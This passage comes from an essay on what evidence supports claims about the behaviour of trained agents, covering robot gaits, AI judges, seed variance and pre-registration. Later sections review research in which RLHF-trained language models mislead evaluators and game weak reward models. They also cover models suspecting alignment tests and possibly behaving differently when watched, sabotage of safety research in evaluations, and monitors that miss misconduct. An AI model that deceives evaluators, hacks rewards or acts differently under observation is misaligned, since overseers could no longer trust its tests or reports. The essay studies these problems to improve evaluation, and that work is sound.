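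The paper acknowledges that its uncertainty estimates describe individual trained policies and leave out the randomness of training. This is an important gap in the trials as evidence for a claim about a training method.

Other robotics groups have spread blind comparisons over several laboratories. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators choose their own tasks and scenes, then run two unidentified policies one after the other. *RoboColosseum* (2026) reports that this produced 612 comparisons at seven institutions, and that the resulting ranking was closer to that of an exhaustive evaluation than the ranking from conventional testing at one site. Varying the tasks and scenes makes it hard to study the effect of one factor. In a feedback paper, a fixed task would be a better test of whether the teacher's answers changed the gait.

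Simulated rollouts are easier to judge because raters can work from video. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) showed people pairs of videos with identical starting conditions and the method names hidden. It found that asking raters for a written reason made their ratings more accurate, which fits the BASALT organisers' experience.

### Ratings, runs and raters

A blind test of the Walker could use ten training runs with feedback and ten without. Pairing every Walker from one group with every Walker from the other gives 100 pairs. For each pair, a program picks a random rollout from each Walker and puts the two clips side by side in random order. Three people who had no part in the training then judge each pair. At 20 seconds a judgement, the rating takes 100 minutes in total.

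The 300 judgements come from only 20 Walkers, so treating them as independent would overstate the evidence, as it does with rollouts. It is safer to shuffle the method labels among the Walkers, keeping each Walker's ratings together, and check how often this produces a difference at least as large as the real one. As in Fisher's exact test, the number of Walkers limits how low the p-value can go, however many people watch the clips.

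Each rater should judge many different pairs, so that one person's taste doesn't determine how a Walker is rated. The researcher can then repeat the analysis leaving out each rater in turn. If the result disappears without one of them, it mostly reflects that person's judgments. The paper should also report how often raters agree on the same pair and how many draws they give. Low agreement may mean that the gaits are hard to tell apart, or that people have different ideas of what is natural.

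### Landing on the left

Yu also ran an experiment that shows why a behaviour claim usually needs more than one number. In the LunarLander task, an agent steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Yu added a requirement that the spacecraft finish on the left half of the pad, and called the new task LunarLeft. The original written reward has no term for this requirement, just as the Walker's reward has no term for legs.

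The teacher was a small language model from Google. It read the goal and the extra requirement in ordinary English, then ranked text descriptions of what each lander did. Other agents learned from the original reward, from a corrected reward that takes off 80 points for finishing on the right, or from a scripted teacher that used the corrected reward. These are averages from the end of training:

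| Training signal | Runs | Landed | Crashed | Left share of endings without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original written reward | 10 | 81% | 5% | 52% |
| Corrected reward | 10 | 71% | 5% | 67% |
| Scripted teacher | 10 | 92% | 2% | 80% |
| AI judge, first version | 5 | 0% | 100% | – |
| AI judge, second version | 5 | 27% | 30% | 99% |

All five of the AI judge's agents in the second version learned to stay on the left, with shares between 97 and 100 per cent. A reader who saw only those shares, in the last column, would conclude that the judge had solved the problem, but one who saw only the landing rates would conclude that it had made a good lander much worse.

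The left share counts only episodes that did not end in a crash, because it makes little difference which side of the pad an agent crashes on. An agent that crashed 99 times and drifted to the left once would therefore have a left share of 100 per cent. The share also includes episodes that ran out of time, which were 43 per cent of the total for the judge's agents.

A user wants the agent to land on the left. The table doesn't give the rate of left-side landings, but its averages put rough limits on it. With the written reward, 95 per cent of episodes avoid a crash and 52 per cent of those end on the left, which is 49 per cent of all episodes. Some episodes ran out of time, 14 per cent of the total. Even if all of those ended on the left, about 35 per cent of episodes would still be left-side landings. For the AI judge, the figure can't exceed 27 per cent. So the agents trained without the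 requirement probably met it more often, because they landed more often. The scripted teacher's agents landed on the left in at least 72 per cent of episodes.

These comparisons are uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the landing rate of the judge's agents runs from 0 to 59 per cent, because there were only five runs and they varied a lot. The agents with written rewards also used a different learning algorithm. The scripted teacher's agents used the same algorithm as the judge's, so they are the better comparison for the quality of the judge's answers.

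Before the runs, Yu set thresholds of at least 70 per cent on the left and at least 80 per cent landed. The judge's agents met the first but not the second, so Yu stopped at five runs as planned. Yu had also recorded a prediction of 70 to 75 per cent on the left and at least 85 per cent landed. The share on the left was far higher than predicted, and the share that landed was far lower. Without the second threshold, it would have been tempting to report only the better-than-expected result on the left.

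### Why a tested judge failed

Before any training, the first version of the judge passed its own test by picking the left-hand landing in 98 per cent of pairs with one landing on each side, but every agent then crashed in every episode.

The test had covered the distinction Yu cared about, but an untrained agent's behaviour doesn't fit either category. Nearly all of the early comparisons were between two crashes. The descriptions didn't include speeds or whether the legs had touched the ground, so the judge couldn't distinguish a near-landing from a high-speed impact, and its answers did little to help the agents learn to land.

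Adding those details raised the judge's accuracy on clearly different crashes from 74 to 78 per cent. On crashes that were almost equally bad, it stayed near chance, at 53 per cent. A gain of four points seems small next to the change in behaviour, from crashing every time to crashing in 30 per cent of episodes. Perhaps small gains matter a lot early in training, or the extra details helped in ways this figure doesn't measure. Either way, judges and human teachers both need testing on the kind of pairs they will see at each stage of training, including the very bad ones.

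The landing rate can also miss landers that have reached the ground and stopped moving. In a separate test on the ordinary LunarLander task, Yu compared the AI judge's answers about pairs of landers with the written reward. The two agreed almost perfectly when one lander had crashed, but in only 62 to 66 per cent of cases when one had come to rest and the other had run out of time. Yu found that 76 per cent of the landers that had run out of time were already standing on both legs and not moving. The environment hadn't counted them as landed because their engines were still firing slightly. The judge's instructions included a gentle landing and low fuel use, but not a requirement that the engines stop.

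This could change the result of LunarLeft. If 76 per cent of the timed-out landers there were also standing still, about 60 per cent of the judge's episodes would count as landings, and about 59 per cent would be landings on the left. With the same correction, the written reward's agents would land in about 92 per cent of episodes but on the left in only 48 per cent, so the judge's agents would be ahead on left-side landings. The 76 per cent comes from different agents, so this is only a guess, but the ranking may depend on what counts as a landing. Yu could settle it by counting the landers that finish upright and motionless on the left half of the pad, with the engines on or off.

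### Comparing whole rollouts

Counting successes loses a lot of information when most rollouts succeed or most fail. In *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, Diaz (2026) compared pairs of agents on the same tasks, drawn from text adventures, office work, programming and simple grid worlds. About 75 per cent of the comparisons were ties when only success counted. Diaz proposes comparing how quickly the two rollouts made progress, which reduced ties to about 35 per cent.

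Suppose rollout A gets 60 per cent of the way through a task in 10 steps and finishes in 40, while rollout B takes 20 steps to get as far but finishes in 30. One of Diaz's measures compares the rollouts at the highest level of progress first, so B wins because it finished sooner. Another counts every level of progress. A reached the first 60 per cent sooner and B completed the remaining 40 per cent sooner, so A wins by 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. Because the measure can decide the winner, a researcher should choose it before seeing the rollouts.

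To check that the extra sensitivity was real, Diaz took agents that solved grid worlds perfectly and added increasing amounts of random behaviour, so the correct ranking was known. Success rates recovered 13 per cent of the correct pairwise orderings, while the new measures recovered more than 94 per cent. When Diaz compared rollouts from the same model as if they came from two models, he found no significant difference on any of the measures.

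The main difficulty with using these measures to support behaviour claims is that they reward speed. Diaz warns that this may not be what people want, and that the levels of progress must reflect real progress. A Walker that moves faster isn't necessarily walking more naturally. The approach suits tasks with clear stages, such as LunarLeft, where it could distinguish a lander that reached the left side and hovered from one that touched down there.

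Comparisons also don't measure how much worse the losing agent was. In Diaz's example, agent A completes all five tasks, while agent B completes only four but finishes each of those one step sooner than A. Diaz considers it a mistake to rank A first, because B wins on four tasks out of five. But if B's failure on the fifth task is a robot falling downstairs, most people would rather have A. A paper that compares rollouts this way should still count serious failures separately.

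### What raters and teachers both miss

Hiding the method's name from the rater doesn't help if the rater can be fooled in the same way as the teacher. A blind rater who saw OpenAI's gripper from the teachers' camera angle would also have thought it was holding the object. The rating would then confirm only that the agent had learned to please people.

The 2021 proposal *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* tells participants to optimise for how the raters will judge them in the competition. It adds that in real applications it would be important to check that the ratings correspond to something of real value.

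The objection matters little if the claim is that a gait looks natural, because the researcher wants to measure people's impressions, so it is fine for raters and teachers to have similar taste. It is more serious if the claim is that a robot holds an object, walks gently or leaves the villagers unharmed, because people can be wrong about these things. Raters then need information that the teachers didn't have, such as a second camera angle or a reading of the forces on the joints. The first LunarLeft judge had the same problem with text, because the description left out the speed.

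Written measures can also miss behaviour that nobody thought to measure. Milani and colleagues suggest tracking simple quantities, such as how far a Minecraft agent moves and how many blocks it places, but warn against training on them because they are easy to exploit. The leg-balance score would also be easy to exploit if it became part of the reward. It is safest as a test that neither the agent nor the teacher has used during training.

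Using both kinds of measurement on the same rollouts makes these mistakes easier to find. If raters dislike a Walker that passes every numerical threshold, the researcher can watch it and may discover a limp that nobody thought to define. If they like one that uses three times the usual energy, the clip didn't show them the problem.

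## The same questions for language-model agents

Researchers train language models on feedback much as they train the Walker. The prompt replaces the starting position, the response is the rollout, and the teacher compares two responses to the same prompt. If the model is an agent that can search the web or run code, those actions are also part of the rollout. The main difference is that the Walker begins as a random network, whereas a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, and usually from examples of good responses, before the feedback begins.

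Papers on language-model agents present similar kinds of evidence in different forms. They print sample conversations instead of showing videos. They report the average score from a reward model instead of return, or a win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the new model's response to a reference response. They also often base claims about a whole method on one checkpoint from one training run.

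A sample conversation has the same weaknesses as a clip, since the model usually picks its words partly at random and somebody chose which response to print. It is also harder to judge, because a reader can't tell whether a summary is accurate without reading the original, whereas anyone can see that a Walker is hopping. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that developers who spot-check a few responses can also be fooled.

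### Scores from other models

The judge behind a win rate is often another language model, and it can have the same blind spots as the reward model used in training. Using several judges helps less than one might hope. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse panels of judges whose scores are averaged. If $J$ judges make errors of the same typical size, and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the panel is worth

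$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In one of their tests, four reward models from three model families were worth about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. They measured the errors against a fifth reward model, though, and any mistakes by the fifth look like mistakes shared by the other four, so the real figure may be higher.

The judges' scores can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge scores long responses half a point too high, the scores are the same as if long responses really were half a point better, and the judges agree in both cases. Detecting the error requires outside information, such as a maths answer that a program can check. When Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Most claims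 about good conduct concern open-ended prompts, where choosing the other reward model as judge could easily have reversed a result.

### Many prompts, one training run

It is cheap to test a language model on thousands of prompts, and the resulting error bars can be tiny. They describe the checkpoint. If the win rate varies between training runs with standard deviation $\sigma_R$, and results vary between prompts with standard deviation $\sigma_P$, then one checkpoint tested on $m$ prompts estimates the method's average win rate with a standard error of

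$$SE = \sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{m}}$$

More prompts shrink only the second term. Suppose a model wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, so that $\sigma_P$ is 49 percentage points, and $\sigma_R$ is 2 points. Going from 1,000 prompts to 100,000 cuts the usual 95 per cent error bar from ±3 points to ±0.3, but the standard error for the method falls only from 2.5 points to 2.0. If a researcher compares two equally good methods with one run each, the win rates will differ by 4 points or more about one time in six, even with 100,000 prompts.

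A researcher with one checkpoint can't calculate $\sigma_R$, because the spread between prompts contains no information about it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project in which researchers had been comparing training recipes as though the same recipe would give the same score twice. For the paper, they reran one recipe with new seeds. They kept the benchmark fixed and had the model always choose its most likely next word, so any spread in scores had to come from training. The variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that papers usually report, so an error bar covering both would be about 1.7 times as wide as the usual one.

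*What Broke & Why* warns against a related mistake in planning experiments. The formula for the number of training runs should use the variation between runs, not the variation between checkpoints of one run or between prompts. Someone who uses the variation between checkpoints because it is easy to measure could plan far too few runs.

Afrin and Shihab turn the point into rules for comparing training methods:

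- Start every group from the same checkpoint for each seed, with the same training and test prompts.
- Give each group the same number of comparisons, training steps, generated tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) and questions to the judges. Otherwise a larger budget could explain the better result.
- Treat the prompts as repeated measurements of one trained model, and base the main test on the differences between seeds.
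- Choose the settings and the stopping point without looking at the final results.

They also applied these rules to a small pilot experiment of their own. For each of three seeds, they trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on preferences about the prompts that divided the judges most and another on preferences about the same number of random prompts. They tested every model on 120 prompts. The models trained on the divisive prompts had higher average scores, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 for the three seeds. The mean advantage was 0.023, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.023 to 0.069.

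All three differences favour the same method, but with three pairs the p-value can't fall below 0.25, because two of the eight possible sign patterns give all three differences the same sign. A p-value below 0.05 would require at least six pairs, so Afrin and Shihab claim neither a benefit nor equivalence. They also list controls they haven't run, including a group with prompts and responses of matching length, because the prompts judges disagree on may be longer.

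### How much retraining changes the result

Several groups retrained language models with new seeds in 2025 and 2026. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code, *SD-Search* (2026) trained a small model to answer questions with a search engine, and *PRIOR* (2026) trained a model that uses tools to answer questions about images. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) tested whether AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex can improve a small language model in several subjects at once. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) looked at political leanings, and *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) looked at ordinary language-understanding tests.

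| Work | Runs per condition | Measure | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 3 | Programming problems solved | Up to 0.5 points for a large model, 0.7 to 1.0 for a small one |
| *SD-Search* | 5 | Exactly correct answers | 0.8 points |
| *PRIOR* | 3 | Correct answers on five benchmarks | 0.2 points from one starting model, 1.1 from another |
| *ParetoRSI-Gym* | 3 | Score in each subject | Mostly 1 to 3 points, but up to 6.9 |
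| *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* | 3 | Agreement with one party's positions | 0.012 to 0.076 |
| *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* | 5 | Accuracy in each task | 0.3 to 4.3 points |

Most of these spreads are smaller than those of simulated robots, probably because every run starts from the same capable model. As with robots, though, they vary widely between tasks. *What Broke & Why* recommends a hundred runs per method to detect a two-point gain, based on a standard deviation of about 5 points. With a standard deviation of 1 point, about five runs would be enough.

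The same number of runs can therefore be enough for one comparison and too few for another. In the search experiment, the new method averaged 42.8 per cent and an older one 40.4, with five runs each. The researchers call the gap consistent but don't claim statistical significance, though Welch's test on their figures gives a p-value of about 0.0015, which would support that claim. The two starting models in *PRIOR* ended up 2.1 points apart after the same training, which is nearly as large a gap. The same starting model led in every run, but with three runs each the p-value is about 0.07. The least certain figure in the table is the average of 63.9 from Codex's attempt to improve coding. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 47 to 81, so we can't tell whether Codex improved on the original model's 65.0.

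Nearly all these measures count correct answers, and such counts can hide differences in behaviour, just as return can. In the coding study, models trained with a strict filter on their test cases solved 61.7 per cent of the problems, and models trained with every test case solved 61.6 per cent. But the programs from the models trained with the filter failed more often by running out of time or memory, across all three seeds.

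The study of political leanings comes closest to measuring conduct. The spread between its runs varied sixfold across models and training methods, and was generally smaller with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Every run used the same training examples, so the spread doesn't show how much a new set of examples would change the result.

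### What it took to reproduce OpenAI's summaries

OpenAI's best-known early success with feedback on language models was a 2020 system that summarised Reddit posts. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt it from scratch using the open model Pythia at 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and repeated the procedure with four random seeds at each size. The reproduction succeeded in that larger models produced better summaries and the two larger sizes outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model OpenAI had released. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the best model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80 per cent of the time.

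Getting there took more than 20 implementation details, some of which Huang and colleagues had to infer from OpenAI's code. For example, a model needs one special marker for the end of a summary and another to pad short texts to a standard length. Many programmers use the same marker for both. Training then ignores the end marker along with the padding, so the model never learns to stop. If a post was too long, the program removed its last paragraph so that the text didn't break off in the middle of a sentence. A summary that didn't end within the limit got a fixed reward of −1, because the reward model had learned to score only finished ones. If a paper reports only that it "used PPO", readers can't tell how it handled any of these details.

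The four seeds revealed a failure that one run might have missed. The policy's total reward for a response $y$ to a post $x$ was

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - 0.05 \times D(x, y)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $D$ measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as. (It is a sum of differences in log-probability, known as the KL divergence.) In two of the runs with the smallest model, $D$ reached about 50 and 85, so the policy was giving up 2.5 and 4.25 points of reward. It still ended with a higher total than the other runs. GPT-3.5 preferred these two models' summaries less than 20 per cent of the time. When Huang and colleagues read the summaries, they found long strings of words with the spaces removed.

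These runs were the best of that size by the usual measure, the reward the policy was trained on. Part of the trouble may have been the small reward model, which agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40 per cent of pairs, worse than chance. The larger ones agreed on 73 and 77 per cent. Two failures in four runs are enough to show that the problem isn't a fluke, but the interval for its rate runs from 7 to 93 per cent.

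Length could also have explained the high win rates, because models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries and GPT-3.5 chose longer summaries more often. Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length relative to the human-written ones, and the feedback-trained models still won more often at every length. The same check showed that an optional training step, which rescales the rewards and had seemed to make summaries worse, had mostly made them shorter. At equal length, models trained with and without it did about equally well.

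### A dispute about misleading answers

In contrast, Wen and colleagues reported that ordinary training on feedback makes language models better at persuading people of wrong answers without making the answers correct more often.

They ran three experiments. In two of them, a model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. One used a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and the other used a general reward model trained on users' preferences between chatbots. In the third experiment, a model wrote short programs and was rewarded when a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They used this reward as a stand-in for human judgement because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

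The researchers then hired people to judge responses from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each story question, with access to the story, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that people accepted as correct, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

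| Experiment | Change in human approval | False positives before training | False positives after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The proportion of correct responses hardly changed. After training, the models invented more convincing quotations and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, and one passed every test its evaluator wrote while failing almost three-quarters of the full set.

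This is good evidence about how people react to these particular models. The judging was blind, the evaluators had money at stake, and most of them made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. But those checks concern the evaluators, while the claim is about what a standard training procedure does. Each experiment compares only one model before training with one model after it.

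Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined that part in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They wanted to build on the work, so they first reran the story experiment with the general reward model. As in the original, the learned reward rose but accuracy didn't. However, their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. The model that Wen and colleagues had released as the starting point already answered B in 88.5 per cent of cases.

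The code seemed to explain the result. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the program cut each one to 482 before giving it to the model in training. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough to settle the answer, and it judged that 88.6 per cent of the training stories didn't. The reward models received none of the story, only the question, the two options and the model's argument. The model in training therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward models couldn't recognise it, so almost the only way to increase the reward was to sound convincing.

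The critics, Chandna and colleagues, gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and rewrote the instructions so that the model reasoned before answering. They report that accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52 to about 50.

They also tried the new model and instructions with the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain came from having the text. But the pattern they call reward hacking, in which the reward rises while accuracy falls, had already disappeared. This doesn't fit their summary, which attributes the pattern entirely to the missing text. The original fall in accuracy was only about two points, which could be chance variation between runs, so its disappearance is weak evidence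 either way. The 23-point gain is much less likely to be chance, although they don't report how much repeated runs would vary, and each run needed eight processors for about three days.

The critics had limited computing time and reran one of the three experiments. They didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the model that had read the stories would mislead people. They also found that the program cut off about a third of the programming problems, but said they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the programming result.

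Wen and colleagues stood by their conclusion in a reply that the critics published with the longer version of their post. They had made the reward models flawed on purpose, to imitate people who lack the time to read a long document. They had never rewarded the model for deceiving people or prompted it to do so, so they considered the deception unintended. They also argued that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

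The reply is reasonable about intention. It is less convincing about realism, because the reward models never saw the story, whereas the human evaluators they stood in for had three minutes with it. Readers also had little chance of noticing this difference. An appendix lists the inputs to each stage of training without mentioning the story, but it also leaves the story out of the model's own inputs, so the omission looks like shorthand.

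As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a perfect reward from the answer key. Those models became more accurate and misled people much less, which shows that the flawed reward mattered and that the learning algorithm worked. The control couldn't have detected that the reward models weren't given the story, because answers can be checked against a key without it.

The original experiments still show that training on feedback can make a model more misleading when its reward model can't check the facts, but they don't show that standard training does so, or how often. Similarly, the two-legged Walker doesn't establish that human feedback has an advantage. Evidence of bad conduct needs to meet the same standard as evidence of good conduct. If a paper used a reward model that secretly had access to the answers and reported that feedback makes models more honest, few readers would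 accept that ordinary feedback does the same.

The missing experiment would train several models with each kind of reward model, with and without the story, and have people judge all of them blind. At the rates Wen and colleagues paid, one judgement on each of 250 answers would cost at most $750 per model, so the computing would probably cost more.

### Training on cases like the test

People use language models in far more varied situations than any test can include. A good test score is therefore ambiguous, because training may have changed the model's behavior in general or only in situations like those in the test.

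*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear example of the narrow kind. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained older versions of the company's Claude models in several ways and measured how often the models misbehaved in a set of fictional dilemmas. Training on similar dilemmas improved the test score, but the models did no better in separate audits of their behaviour.

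Such an improvement may do little to reduce misbehaviour in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40 per cent of test-like situations and 10 per cent of others, and that test-like situations make up 5 per cent of those it encounters in use. If training removes the misbehaviour only in test-like situations, the rate falls from 40 per cent to 0 on the test, but only from 11.5 per cent to 9.5 per cent in use.

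Other kinds of training carried over better. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in the test's fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped. The test is much better evidence here because the model had to apply what it learned to a different kind of situation. The same score of nearly zero can therefore support a broad claim or a very narrow one, depending on the training data. Readers can't tell which unless the paper describes how its training examples differ from its test.

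### When the model suspects a test

A language model can often work out that a situation looks artificial, whereas a Walker cannot detect that a researcher is measuring its gait. In tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96 per cent of cases, according to the institute's report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

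This doesn't show that the model behaved differently because of the thought, but a low rate of misbehaviour in such a test mostly measures what the model does when it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns that a model that can deceive and is aware it is being evaluated may appear harmless in testing and act differently once in use.

Suppose a model behaves well in all 500 cases of a test. The 95 per cent interval for its rate of misbehaviour runs from 0 to 0.7 per cent. If the model wrote that it might be in a test in 480 of those cases, only 20 show how it behaves when it doesn't write this, and their interval runs from 0 to 17 per cent. Even that may be too optimistic, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, and the 20 cases may be unusual in other ways.

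Models' awareness of being tested can also bias a comparison between two training methods. Suppose both methods produce models that never misbehave when they suspect a test and misbehave 10 per cent of the time when they don't. If the first method's models suspect a test in half the cases and the second's in 96 per cent, their measured rates of misbehaviour will be 5 per cent and 0.4 per cent. The second method will look more than twelve times better, even though its models differ only in how often they suspect a test. More prompts and training runs would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't remove this bias.

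Researchers therefore need to measure whether a model recognizes tests as well as how it behaves. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in simulated work as research assistants at an AI company. It also examined how readily the models tried to distinguish tests from real use, and how well they could do it. Their ability matters because a model that can tell the two apart could behave well in tests and badly in real use, while one that suspects a test everywhere may behave the same way in both.

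One way to check is to run the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test, and compare the rates of misbehaviour. If the rates differ, the test score can't be taken as a measure of how the model behaves in real use. If they are the same, the result is reassuring only if removing the signs made the model less suspicious that it was being tested.

Records of what agents do in real use would be more direct evidence, and developers already use other AI models to review agents' actions and written reasoning. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this review possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A monitor can also miss misconduct. If it catches half of all cases, the true rate is twice the recorded one. A training method that makes misconduct harder to spot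 will therefore seem to have reduced it.

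## Evidence required for each kind of claim

A researcher with one good video and no money for more training runs can still publish an honest paper if it claims only what one video can show. The table below lists the evidence required for each common claim about behaviour. It is a proposal based on published advice on robot videos, statistics and experimental design, and no conference has adopted it.

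| Claim | Evidence needed | Minimum report |
|---|---|---|
| "It can do this" | One documented agent, with unselected footage | The training settings, the number of runs and rollouts, and how the researchers chose the clips |
| "This agent does it reliably" | A success rate over random rollouts of the frozen policy | The definition of success, the starting conditions, the counts and a 95 per cent interval |
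| "The method yields such agents" | About ten independent training runs and a direct measure of the behaviour | The result of every run, an interval calculated from runs, and a description of the failures |
| "It does so more often than another method" | Equal runs, feedback and tuning for both methods | Both counts, the size of the difference and every setting tried |
| "The feedback is the cause" | Control groups that differ only in the feedback | The same measure for every control group |
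| "The learned reward captures the intent" | A retraining test on frozen rewards from several runs | The new agents' behaviour and their return under the learned reward |
| "People can teach this" | Several teachers from outside the project, each with a separate training run | The instructions, hours and pay, how consistent the teachers were, and a result for each teacher |

A paper has to meet the standard only for the claims it makes, but strong evidence for one claim doesn't make up for missing evidence for another. For example, a hundred runs in which the authors gave the feedback are no evidence that other people could teach the same gait.

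One hand-picked clip is enough to prove that an agent can do something. The table also lists unselected footage because readers tend to take a published clip as typical, and random clips take almost no effort to record. If the behaviour is rare, the paper can show its best clip next to the random ones.

Ten runs is a compromise. If all ten succeed, it is fairly safe to say that the method usually works, but a claim that failures are rare needs many more runs.

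Patterson and colleagues recommend comparing methods in two stages. First, the researcher tries a range of settings for each method, with several runs per setting. If the best setting lies at the edge of the range, a better one may lie outside it, so the researcher widens the range and tries again. In the second stage, the researcher starts new runs with the chosen settings and compares the methods on those. Tuning this way with human teachers would take a huge number of answers, so most researchers will have to tune with a scripted teacher and say so in the paper.

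### Filing the plan before the runs

Good conduct can usually be measured in several ways, which gives a researcher several chances to find a difference. If two methods produce equally good Walkers and the researcher compares them on five unrelated measures, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 23 per cent. Pre-registration guards against this by having the researcher write down the measure, the test and the decision rule before the runs.

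Yu's 2026 study of learning from comparisons is a useful model because it documents the whole procedure. For each main claim, Yu wrote a file before the runs that contained:

- the statistical test
- the correction for doing several tests at once
- the decision rule
- a prediction of the result.

Yu used Holm's correction. With five tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/5 (0.01), the next smallest below 0.05/4, and so on until one fails.

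One of the decision rules excluded larger versions of a maze task because the standard algorithm PPO failed on them with some seeds. Without such a rule, dropping a task after seeing the results would look suspicious.

Yu tuned the methods on seeds 100 to 109 and evaluated them on seeds 1 to 10, or 0 to 9 for the longest experiments. This keeps luck in the tuning runs out of the results. A small flaw is that seed 0 was also a pilot seed. Yu kept the pilot runs out of the results, but a choice made after watching seed 0 might still happen to suit that seed.

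The paper also lists every prediction that turned out wrong, and nine of its ten registered experiments had at least one. For example, Yu expected a stronger AI judge to narrow the gap in accuracy between ranking outcomes and scoring them from 0 to 10, but the gap widened from 7.2 to 10.5 percentage points. Because the predictions are on file, Yu can't claim that the theory had implied the surprising results all along.

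Another appendix lists ten deviations and bugs, including a mistake that few papers would mention. Yu's first version of a rival method failed on a simple balancing task because it differed from the published algorithm. Yu corrected it before the registered comparison.

A pre-registration file released with a paper can't prove when its author wrote it, so depositing it with a public registry would be better. Pre-registration also doesn't guarantee a good measure. Yu's landing rate may have been a poor one because it missed landers that were already standing still.

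### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, requires authors to fill in a checklist of 16 questions, but doesn't require pre-registration. It rejects papers without the checklist before they are reviewed. The 2026 template lets authors answer yes, no or not applicable, with a justification of one or two sentences (NeurIPS, 2026).

The statistics question is whether the paper reports suitable error bars or other information about statistical significance. Authors should answer yes if at least the experiments behind their main claims have error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. They should also explain what variation the error bars cover and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. Following this advice would clear up several of the ambiguous error bars in feedback papers.

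A "yes" doesn't show that a paper has enough runs, because the guidance sets no minimum. A researcher with three Walkers and 300 rollouts could answer yes with an interval calculated from the rollouts, provided the paper says so. The question also doesn't cover whether the measure fits the claim, whether the researchers chose it in advance, or how they picked their videos. *PEBBLE* appeared at a different conference, but it could have supported a "yes" with the standard deviations over ten runs in its benchmark results, even though those results don't measure how the Walker uses its legs.

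The answer need not be accurate either. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, propose a way to learn separate rewards for users who want different things. They answered yes to the statistics question and wrote that they report "standard error across multiple seeds for all results". But their table of reward-model accuracy gives standard deviations over three seeds for a small language model and results from a single seed for the larger Llama 2. This probably doesn't change their conclusion, because their method reached 76 per cent accuracy with Llama 2 while the best rival reached 50, and the small model's scores varied by only about two points between seeds. They also answered yes to the question about open code and data, then explained that they would release them later.

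Other questions in the NeurIPS checklist are more relevant to claims about behaviour. They ask whether the claims in the abstract match the results, whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments, and whether the paper gives the full instructions and pay for human participants. Answers to the computing question could show that some runs failed, but not how many Walkers fell over. Researchers who do the teaching themselves could probably mark the question about participants as not applicable.

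### Testing the Walker claim

By the table's standards, the evidence from Lee and colleagues supports only an "it can do this" claim, that a Walker can learn to use both legs from 200 comparisons. The general claim that human feedback avoids reward exploitation remains untested.

A proper test could start with 20 pilot runs using the benchmark reward, which need no human teachers and would give a rough estimate of how often that reward leads to a one-legged gait. If about 16 of the 20 Walkers hop, ten runs per group should be enough for the main study. If feedback then produced a two-legged gait in 90 per cent of runs, against 20 per cent for the benchmark reward, ten runs of each would have about an 84 per cent chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. If only half the pilot Walkers hop, the study would need about 25 runs per group, and so 25 teachers.

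Assuming that ten is enough, the main study would have five groups:

| Group | What the agents learn from | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 200 comparisons, from a different outside teacher for each run | 10 |
| Benchmark | The benchmark reward | 10 |
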